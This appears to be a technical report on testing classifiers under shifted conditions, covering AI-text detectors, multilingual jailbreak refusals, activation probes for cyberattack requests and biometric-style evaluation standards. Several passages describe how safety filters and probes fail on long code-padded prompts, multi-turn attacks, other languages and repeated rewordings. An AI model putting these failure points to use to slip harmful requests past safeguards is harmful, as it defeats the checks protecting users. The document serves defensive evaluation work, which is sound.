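Across the 13 detectors, false positive rates on the unedited documents ranged from 0% to 100%. This range is hard to interpret because Park and colleagues rescaled every detector's scores to between 0 and 1 and used a threshold of 0.5 for all of them, and they warn that other thresholds would give different rates. The study also has no machine-written texts, so a detector that never flags anything would have a perfect score.

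### Short passages

Many detectors calculate a score for each token (a word or part of a word) and average the scores. An average over few tokens varies more, so the scores of human texts spread out as the texts get shorter. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out the effect on a preset threshold. If the mean score of human text stays the same at every length, a threshold set on passages of n₀ tokens gives this false positive rate on passages of n tokens:

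1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))

Here z is the distance from the mean to the threshold, in standard deviations, at length n₀. For a false positive rate of 5%, z is 1.645. Shortening the input from 200 tokens to 10 reduces the distance to 1.645 × √0.05 = 0.37, and the false positive rate rises to 36%.

Janga and Zhan set thresholds for three detectors of machine-generated text using 200-token human passages from Wikipedia, news and product reviews. On 10-token passages, Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, wrongly flagged 29.4% of human texts. A detector based on log-likelihood, which measures how predictable a text is to a single model, flagged 1.0%. Its mean score for human text falls in short passages, probably because the model has less context for its predictions, and this drop outweighs the wider spread of scores that would otherwise cause more false flags. The same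 change in length can therefore make one detector flag many human texts and another miss many machine texts.

Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average false positive rate back to 5% at every length, but short passages still contained less evidence. With these thresholds, Binoculars detected 59% of machine-written passages at 200 tokens and 11% at 10. Janga and Zhan propose that a detector should give no verdict at lengths where it cannot reach a minimum detection rate. With a minimum of 80%, all three detectors would have abstained at every length tested.

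The mix of sources changed along with passage length. Few of the news articles had 200 tokens, so news made up 2.5% of the longest passages and a third of the shorter ones. Source strongly affects these detectors' error rates. With a single threshold for all 50-token passages, the log-likelihood detector wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages.

### New topics and new generators

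*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), an early large benchmark for detectors of machine-generated text, contains more than six million texts from 11 language models in eight domains. The 12 detectors that Dugan and colleagues tested often failed on text from unfamiliar models or sampling methods, although many developers claimed at the time that their detectors were at least 99% accurate.

More recent results suggest that an unfamiliar topic can worsen a detector's performance more than an unfamiliar generator can. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to classify academic texts as human, machine or mixed. The training texts were student theses and paper abstracts, and the machine text came from four families of models.

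| Test texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiar domains and generators | 93.7% |
| New generator | 92.7% |
| New domain | 72.7% |
| New domain and new generator | 67.7% |

Further training on labelled examples from the new domain raised the score from 72.7% to 91.5%, so most of the loss came from a lack of training data from that domain. The one-point loss for a new generator may not hold for a model that writes very differently from the four families.

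A generator's release date does not reliably predict how hard its text is to detect. In *LLMTrace* (2025), one detector scored higher on newer generators than on older ones, probably because the detector's training data contained plenty of text from models like the newer ones and little from small, older models.

### Ranking measures and preset thresholds

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC, which measures only how well the scores rank machine texts above human ones. If every text on a new topic scored 0.3 higher, the AUC for that topic would not change, but the false positive rate at a preset threshold could rise from 1% to 50%. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) adds that AUC gives equal weight to all false positive rates, including rates far too high to accept in practice.

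Shen and colleagues' results on MAGE, a collection with ten sources of text and 27 generators, show how far the two kinds of measure can diverge. With all ten sources in the training data, the detector's AUC was 0.982. When they held out each source in turn, the AUC averaged 0.934, which is still high. But a preset threshold of 0.95 on the probability that a text was machine-written would have wrongly flagged 60.4% of human texts from the held-out sources. On familiar sources, the detector's accuracy on human texts and its accuracy on machine texts averaged 89.2%, so it wrongly flagged at most 21.6% of human texts at the threshold used there.

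Many papers report a third figure, the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. For Shen and colleagues' detector, it fell from 80.1% to 58.8%. Researchers usually pick the threshold on the test set itself, which requires labelled human texts from the new source, so this figure measures performance after recalibration rather than at a preset threshold. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) reports detection rates at a false positive rate of 5%, also with the threshold taken from each test set, but adds a stricter test. For each of eight detectors, the researchers chose a threshold that flagged at most 5% of 2,000 human texts, then applied it unchanged to other benchmarks.

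Comparing a detector's AUC with the share of machine texts it catches helps a tester decide whether to adjust its threshold or retrain it. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026), a detector moved to Wikipedia text had an AUC of 0.908 but caught only 48.0% of machine texts at its default threshold of 0.5. It still ranked most machine texts above most human ones, so a lower threshold would catch many more. Shen and colleagues also tested a detector on a different benchmark from the one it was trained on. Its AUC was 0.920, but it caught only 4.2% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%, even with the best threshold for the new texts. Some human texts evidently scored as high as nearly all the machine ones. Changing the threshold can't fix that, so the developer would have to retrain the detector.

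### Harmful requests in other languages

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out that a filter can score well in English and fail in other languages because its training never covered them. The paper therefore also tests its filter on PolyGuardPrompts, a set of about 29,000 prompt-response pairs in 17 languages.

Translating the same prompts into several languages comes close to changing only the language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. They gave each prompt ten times in each language to 61 configurations from five model families and collected 1.9 million responses. They tested whether the language models themselves refused the requests, so their results do not directly measure separate filters.

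Earlier work suggested that models would give the most harmful answers in languages with little text on the web. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English, including all 16 versions of xAI's Grok, which gave harmful answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Many configurations are the same model with different sampling settings, so the 22 are far from independent. Even so, English is not always the safest language, and a tester cannot assume that a language effect found in one family of models will hold in another.

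A model may also refuse a request because it misunderstood the request. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's responses for such refusals and found that they changed the rate of harmful answers by less than one percentage point. They also fitted a statistical model with separate terms for a configuration's general safety, a prompt's difficulty, a language's difficulty and any extra difficulty of a particular prompt in a particular language. The last term helped identify several badly mistranslated prompts, although translation quality explained only about 1% of its variation. Translated prompts also omit requests that people make only in their own language, so a multilingual filter needs to be tested on prompts that native speakers wrote.

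### Probes on other sources, lengths and formats

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a bad answer could cause serious harm. The synthetic training messages varied in language, tone, style and length. A probe trained on one variety, such as short messages, did about as well on the others. AUC on held-out synthetic messages was above 0.99.

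On six outside collections, including medical dialogues and social media posts, the average AUC was 0.916, and the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%. The variations in the synthetic training data did not cover all the ways these collections differed from it. For example, synthetic messages averaged 99 tokens, while the averages for the outside collections ranged from 23 to 804. The probes also raised false alarms on very short posts without context, such as "What's the schedule?" Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from a collection to the training data noticeably improved the results.

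*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger change in length. The Google DeepMind team trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using 3,175 mostly short prompts. They chose each probe's threshold on separate short prompts by minimising a weighted error that counted a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. They made long test prompts by attaching whole code repositories to short requests. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

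The last two rows of the table are filters, made by instructing a language model to classify the prompt.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaging all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe with a learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
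| Probe using the best 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging fails because the harmless code dilutes the harmful request's score. Suppose each of the request's 100 tokens scores +5 and each token of code scores −1. The average is +5 for the request alone, but −0.94 with 9,900 tokens of code around it. Taking the highest score instead causes false alarms on long prompts. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens causes a false alarm 1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens almost always does. Averaging within short windows and then taking the highest average largely avoids both problems. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

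All the long prompts contained code, so the probes might behave differently on a long novel or contract. The window probe also did worse when the format changed, missing 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The training data contained only 41 examples of such attacks.

Changes of format can also cause false alarms. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests a text-similarity check on AI agents. At the chosen threshold, the check wrongly flagged none of 192 replies from each of two models. With new request templates and source formats, it wrongly flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. The templates and formats changed together, so the test cannot separate their effects. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that developers of jailbreak detectors often set thresholds on curated harmless prompts that differ substantially from what people type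 into a chatbot.

Unlike a text filter, a probe can also be affected by updates to the language model, which can change the activations even if users send exactly the same prompts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that ordinary updates moved the false positive rate at the old threshold while AUC changed little. Checking AUC missed most of the damaging updates. A general test for changed inputs caught most of them but also raised an alarm for about half of the harmless updates. Running trusted harmless prompts through the updated model and counting how many crossed the threshold was a better check, and it requires no examples of attacks.

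### Labels produced by a language model

Many of these tests use a language model to label the responses, because experts cannot read a million of them. Label errors matter most when the false positive rate is low. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prompts labelled harmless are actually harmful. A filter that catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag 18 of the 20 and about 10 of the other 980. Its measured false positive rate will be 2.8%, almost three times the true rate.

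McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how high the stakes were in each outside conversation, from 1 to 10. To check the ratings, two people rated each of 20 conversations from every collection. They agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of high-or-low judgements and with each other on 78%, so GPT-4o's labels were about as good as one person's. On a collection that often required cultural knowledge, they agreed with GPT-4o on only 75% and with each other on only 58%.

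McKenzie and colleagues had removed conversations with middling ratings, so this check did not test the probes or the reviewers on the doubtful cases that real traffic contains. GPT-4o had also written the training messages, so a probe could score well against GPT-4o's labels by learning that model's particular idea of high stakes. Scoring the probe against the human ratings alone would help reveal this, but 120 conversations are too few for a precise answer.

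Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to judge whether responses were safe. Two of them labelled 300 responses and agreed with it on 93% to 97%. Raw agreement can mislead when most responses are safe. Two judges who each call 95% of responses safe at random will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

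Agreement was high, at 0.80 to 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three judges from different companies also agreed well on another 9,450 responses, which makes it less likely that GPT-5.2 was favouring models from its own maker.

The evidence is weaker for individual languages because the human check included only 30 responses in each. Even perfect agreement on 30 responses would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 10%. Native speakers checked the Chinese, Thai and Bengali responses, but the reviewers read those in other foreign languages through Google Translate, which could hide a harmful detail.

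A filter's score also depends on which labels people recheck. HaloGuard's developers list prompts that an English benchmark labels harmful but they consider safe, such as "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination". These corrections look reasonable, but if developers recheck only the labels that count against their filter, each correction raises its score and errors in its favour remain. A random sample avoids this bias if the people labelling it see neither the model's label nor the filter's answer. Prediction-powered inference can then combine those human labels with the model's labels on all the other cases.

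## What carries over from biometric testing to other classifiers

Biometric testers have had an international standard for testing and reporting since 2006. Similar rules for language models are still being developed. In January 2026 NIST asked for comments on a draft guide to automated benchmarks. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Much of what biometric testers do would also work for a text filter or an X-ray classifier, but some of it depends on features that only biometric systems have.

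### Rules for testing and reporting

The current framework is ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021). It covers planning, data collection, analysis and reporting, and one of its aims is to make clear how far a result applies.

A report should therefore name the type of test. For a chatbot's filter, a technology evaluation would run the filter on stored requests. A scenario evaluation would give volunteers tasks to do with the chatbot, and could show how often they reword and retry a blocked request. An operational evaluation would sample real conversations. Any of the three could produce a false positive rate of 1%, but only the rate from an operational evaluation would describe the filter's actual users.

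The report should also list the test conditions. ISO/IEC separates channel effects, which come from the sensor and the transmission, from presentation effects, such as the angle of a face. In text, a scanner that drops accents produces a channel effect, and a writer's slang is closer to a presentation effect. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021) advises US defence evaluators to tell users which conditions a test covered, so that users know where to expect the measured performance.

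People in a biometric test should not appear in the training data, because an algorithm may recognise them better than it recognises people it was not trained on. Test data should be separated in the same way by patient for X-rays, by author for detectors of AI-written text, and by family of similar requests for filters. If a developer makes 50 requests by putting different chemicals into one sentence, all 50 should go into either the training data or the test data.

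Test results should include inputs that the system can't process. ISO/IEC defines a failure to acquire as a failure to produce features suitable for comparison, and its generalized error rates include such failures. Suppose a filter receives 1,000 harmful requests, fails to process 50 because they are too long, and misses 38 of the rest. Its miss rate is 4.0% on the requests it processed. If the chatbot answers requests that the filter can't process, the miss rate rises to 8.8% (88 of 1,000). If the chatbot blocks them instead, the miss rate falls to 3.8% (38 of 1,000), but long harmless requests become false positives. A tester has to report how many inputs the filter couldn't process and what the product does with them.

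Reports need both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, because a filter that blocks every request has a miss rate of zero. They also need to give these rates at a threshold that the tester fixed before the test. A curve of one error rate against the other helps a customer choose a threshold, but the customer can't choose a new one for every batch of unlabelled requests.

The last rule is to document the sample. ISO/IEC distinguishes the test crew, the people who take part, from the target population, the people the application will serve. A filter's developer can describe the same difference by recording who wrote the requests, when and in which languages, who labelled them, and how many were discarded. The number discarded matters because removing doubtful requests, as McKenzie and colleagues did with those that had middling ratings, makes the test easier.

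### Validation under the conditions of the case

Forensic voice comparison applies these rules to a single decision. A court may want to know whether a suspect made a threatening telephone call. The examiner compares two explanations: that the suspect is the speaker, or that the speaker is someone else from a relevant population, for example men with the same accent. The likelihood ratio is

LR = P(evidence | same speaker) / P(evidence | different speakers)

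Suppose a similarity score is 100 times as probable if two recordings come from the same speaker as if they come from different speakers, when both recordings are clear. Over a bad telephone line, it is only 5 times as probable. If 50 men, including the suspect, were equally likely to have made the call, the prior odds that the suspect made it are 1 to 49. Given the score, the probability that he is the speaker is 100 / 149, or 67%, if the recordings are clear, and 5 / 54, or 9%, if the line is bad. An examiner who validated the system only on clear recordings would greatly overstate the evidence from the bad line.

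*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021), a statement by 13 authors, dates calls for validation under casework conditions back to the 1960s. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) lists five conditions that validation should reflect: channel, language, duration, speaking style and recording quality. Validation should also check calibration, which here means that a likelihood ratio of 100 is neither too strong nor too weak for the evidence.

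*Validation of an ECAPA-TDNN system for Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition* (2023) reports that the system did very well on data modelled on one typical case, but warns that the result does not extend to all populations and conditions. A court should check whether the system has been tested on data that represent the case in front of it.

Practitioners disagree about how to meet this demand. *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023) defends testing the competence of human experts who analyse voices by ear and by acoustic measurement, and rejects the view that there is only one acceptable way to show validity. This objection is reasonable when a case is so unusual that nobody can collect enough similar recordings. But the court then needs to know that an expert's success on other kinds of recording is weaker evidence.

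The same principle would help a university that suspects a student of using AI to write an essay. If the essay has 150 words and the student is not a native English speaker, the relevant figure is the detector's false positive rate on short essays by such students, rather than its rate on long Wikipedia passages.

### Tests on data that developers never see

In sequestered testing, developers hand over their software and an independent tester runs it on data they never see. NIST already used this approach in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006*. The later procedure, which Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, describe, has four main steps:

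1. The developer trains an algorithm and sends it to NIST as a finished software library.
2. NIST runs it on a few validation images to check that it gives the same output as on the developer's computers.
3. NIST measures its speed and then runs the full test.
4. NIST publishes the error rates, including rates for particular populations and types of image.

The software must not contact a server or adapt to the test images. Grother and colleagues justify the ban on adaptation by noting that customers almost always use face recognition algorithms as shipped. The software must also return a template (its stored description of a face) even when it finds no face, so a developer can't improve a score by leaving out the hardest photographs.

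Scores alone still give developers some information about hidden data. A developer who submitted 20 versions and advertised the best score would benefit from luck, as in the earlier example of choosing among 20 models. NIST therefore accepts one submission per developer every four months in its main face recognition tests. At that rate, submitting 20 versions would take more than six years.

A drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the labels. Zhang and colleagues found badly mistranslated prompts in their multilingual test by examining individual items, which nobody outside the testing organisation could do with a sequestered set. Hiding the data also doesn't make it representative, so a secret collection of daylight photographs still provides no evidence about performance at night.

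### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST launched AITE, a programme that tests other kinds of AI on sequestered data. Outside organisations can supply a private dataset and a task, and developers can submit models (NIST, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map*, 2026). A hospital could learn how leading models perform on its images without publishing the images. AITE begins with three image-analysis tasks for vision-language models, which take images and written instructions and answer in text.

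| | Face programme | AITE |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Face recognition | Three tasks at first, with hundreds planned |
| Software | Algorithms built for faces | Any model that fits NIST's interface |
| Test data | Images held by NIST | Datasets from outside providers |
| Published results | Error rates by population and image type | One overall score per task so far |

NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists scores for one open-source model from autumn 2025, "Example Model 1". Lower scores are better on all three measures. The last column shows the score of a program that ignores the images and always gives the best fixed answer.

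| Test | Items | Score (95% interval) | Fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 or lower |
| Genome variants | 10,000 | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) | 0.50 |
| Public safety events | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) | 1.00 |

Quantum dots are tiny structures that trap electrons. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Test Specification Quantum Dot Control* (2026) evaluates a model that takes part of a measurement diagram as input and outputs the probabilities of no dot, one dot and two dots. The score is the average squared difference between these probabilities and the labels, so lower is better. The example model did worse than a program that always gives each state a probability of one third. Such a program would score (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) / 3 = 0.22 when the label is certain, and less when the label is a mixture of states.

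In the genome test, the model judges whether a set of proposed DNA variants is entirely correct. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Test Specification Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026) defines the score as the average of the two error rates, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.50. The model also did worse than 0.50 on images that NIST took mainly from difficult regions of the genome.

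The third task is to decide whether three video frames show a public safety event. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Test Specification Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) fixes the costs of errors and an event rate of 1% in advance. The score is

C = P_miss + β × P_false alarm, where β = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (0.99 / 0.01)

The specification treats a false alarm as 20 times as bad as a miss, so β is 1,980. A single false alarm among at most 3,000 harmless items would add at least 0.66 to the score, so the published 0.069 implies no false alarms and a miss rate of 6.9%. This weighting is surprising for an emergency service. If a miss were instead 20 times as bad as a false alarm, β would be 4.95, and a miss rate of 2% with a false alarm rate of 1% would also score about 0.07. Publishing the two error rates with the score would remove this ambiguity.

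The good score on public safety also comes from a fairly narrow test. The videos are scripted, and when there is an event, the three frames show its beginning, middle and end. A system monitoring a live camera would have to find those moments itself. NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. AITE has so far adopted the face programme's secrecy but not its breakdown of results by condition.

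### A test for a harmful-request filter

A tester could combine these practices to evaluate a filter that gives each request a score and blocks it above a threshold. The design has three conditions with two values each, which makes eight cells:

- **Language:** English or Swahili
- **Length:** under 100 tokens or over 10,000
- **Format:** one message or several turns of conversation

The tester first sets the threshold so that the filter blocks 1% of harmless short English requests sent in a single message. These requests represent the reference condition, as ISO/IEC 21472 uses the term. With 10,000 requests, the threshold would be the score that 100 of them exceed. The tester then keeps this threshold fixed and tests the filter on new requests in all eight cells, including the reference cell.

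To estimate a rate p to within a margin d at 95% confidence, the tester needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² = 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.003² ≈ 4,200

independent harmless requests. That gives 1% plus or minus 0.3 points in each cell, and the eight cells need about 34,000 requests in addition to those used to set the threshold. If the tester wrote them in groups of ten from shared templates, and errors within a group had a correlation of 0.1, each cell would need about 8,000 for the same precision. Harmful requests can be fewer because the miss rate needs less precision. To measure a miss rate of 10% to within 3 points takes about 380 per cell, or 3,100 in all.

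Translating the same requests into each language makes the comparison between languages more precise. With separate samples and a 1% block rate in both languages, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.4 points. With translated requests, suppose the filter blocks 42 in each language and 30 of these are the same requests. Only the 24 requests blocked in just one language add uncertainty, so the margin falls to about 0.2 points. The tester should still add requests written by native speakers.

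Label errors can greatly inflate a low false positive rate, so reviewers should recheck the labels of the blocked requests in each cell. Mixing in unblocked requests keeps reviewers from knowing which requests the filter blocked.

The table shows invented results.

| Language and length | False positives, one message | False positives, several turns | Missed, one message | Missed, several turns |
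|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 1.0% | 1.2% | 10% | 14% |
| English, long | 1.1% | 1.5% | 18% | 30% |
| Swahili, short | 2.5% | 2.9% | 12% | 17% |
| Swahili, long | 2.8% | 6.0% | 20% | 45% |

A tester who changed one condition at a time would test only four cells. Compared with the reference cell, Swahili adds 1.5 points to the false positive rate, length adds 0.1 and several turns add 0.2. Adding these effects to the reference rate predicts 2.8% for long Swahili conversations, less than half the 6.0% in the table.

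Separate thresholds are more practical here than in face recognition, because software can count tokens exactly and usually identify the language, while police would have to guess a stranger's ethnicity from a picture. A higher threshold for short Swahili messages might lower their false positive rate to 1% without causing too many misses. On long Swahili conversations, the filter already misses 45% of harmful requests and a higher threshold would make it miss more, so the developer would have to retrain it.

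An independent tester could keep all the requests secret and give the developer only this table. The developer would learn which conditions the classifier handles poorly but would have to collect other examples to improve it, which makes it harder to train for the test.

### Limits of the comparison with biometrics

Whether two photographs show the same person doesn't depend on what reviewers think, but the correct label for other classifiers can be harder to settle. Whether a question about poisons is harmful may depend on who asks it and why, and doctors can disagree about a faint shadow on an X-ray. Labels can be probabilities, as they are in NIST's work on quantum dots, but NIST calculates those from physical principles and had four experts inspect the results. If a request were labeled 0.7 because seven of ten reviewers considered it harmful, the label would depend on who the reviewers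 were. For a filter, it is often better to ask reviewers whether a request breaks a specific written rule, and to report separately the requests on which they still disagree. For a disease, a biopsy may settle the answer later, but only for patients who get one.

It is also easier to list what can go wrong with a photograph of a face than everything people might type into a chatbot. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, offers a method for describing such open-ended conditions, with automatic trains as the main example. An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a system has to work. The method has five steps:

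1. List the things that can occur, such as signals, vehicles and weather, with their properties.
2. Divide each property into ranges, for example short, medium and long distances. Each combination of ranges is a class of situations.
3. Estimate how common each range is, and describe how the properties depend on one another. Software then calculates a probability for every class.
4. Draw test cases from the classes according to these probabilities.
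5. Stop when there are enough cases to establish the required accuracy at the chosen level of confidence.

Ideally, the tester keeps dividing the classes until the system is equally likely to fail on any case within a class. Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly achievable in practice but argues that a rough model is better than none.

Weighting the filter's cells by the probabilities corrects a misleading average. The mean false positive rate over the eight cells is 2.4%, but if 93% of harmless traffic is short English single messages and each other cell supplies 1%, the rate in use is 1.1%. However, a test set of 34,000 requests drawn in those proportions would contain only 340 from long Swahili conversations, and the margin of error on their 6.0% false positive rate would be 2.5 points instead of 0.7. Testing the same number of requests from each cell and then weighting the results gives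 both a usable overall rate and a precise figure for the worst cell. Neither approach covers a condition that nobody listed, so the operator also has to look for real requests that fit none of the classes.

No list of probabilities covers an attacker who looks for the filter's weak points. The ISO/IEC framework explicitly excludes deliberate attempts to defeat a system, which other biometric standards cover. A filter needs a separate test for such attacks even more than a passport gate does, because an attacker can try again within seconds. If the filter catches 90% of attempts and the result for each rewording is independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one through.

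Face recognition companies also train their algorithms on private data, so secret training data is less of a difference between biometric algorithms and other classifiers than it may seem. Sequestering the test data keeps it out of training, and using recent data helps further. NIST dates all three AITE datasets to April 2026, after the example model's release. But a tester who doesn't know what a general model was trained on can't tell whether Swahili is new to it. The tester can report the error rate for Swahili without claiming to measure how the model performs on an unfamiliar language.

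Frequent updates are harder to deal with. A face algorithm stays fixed until the customer upgrades it, but a company may change a chatbot's model every few weeks, so one submission every four months would leave most versions untested. A practical compromise is to run a small set of trusted requests after every update and the full sequestered test after major ones, and to name the exact version beside each result. The tester should keep some requests in reserve, since repeated runs on the same set gradually reveal which responses score well.

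Enrolment has only partial counterparts in other classifiers. Some X-ray classifiers compare a new scan with the patient's earlier one, which works much like a reference sample. A filter may receive a few example requests in its instructions, or a customer may set its threshold on a calibration set. These examples and calibration sets can also differ from the conditions of use, as when a customer calibrates on short English messages and the users write long Swahili ones. A bad calibration set affects everyone who uses the filter, whereas a bad passport photograph mainly causes errors for one traveller. A tester should therefore test new requests with several calibration sets, not just one, and report how much the error rates change between sets.
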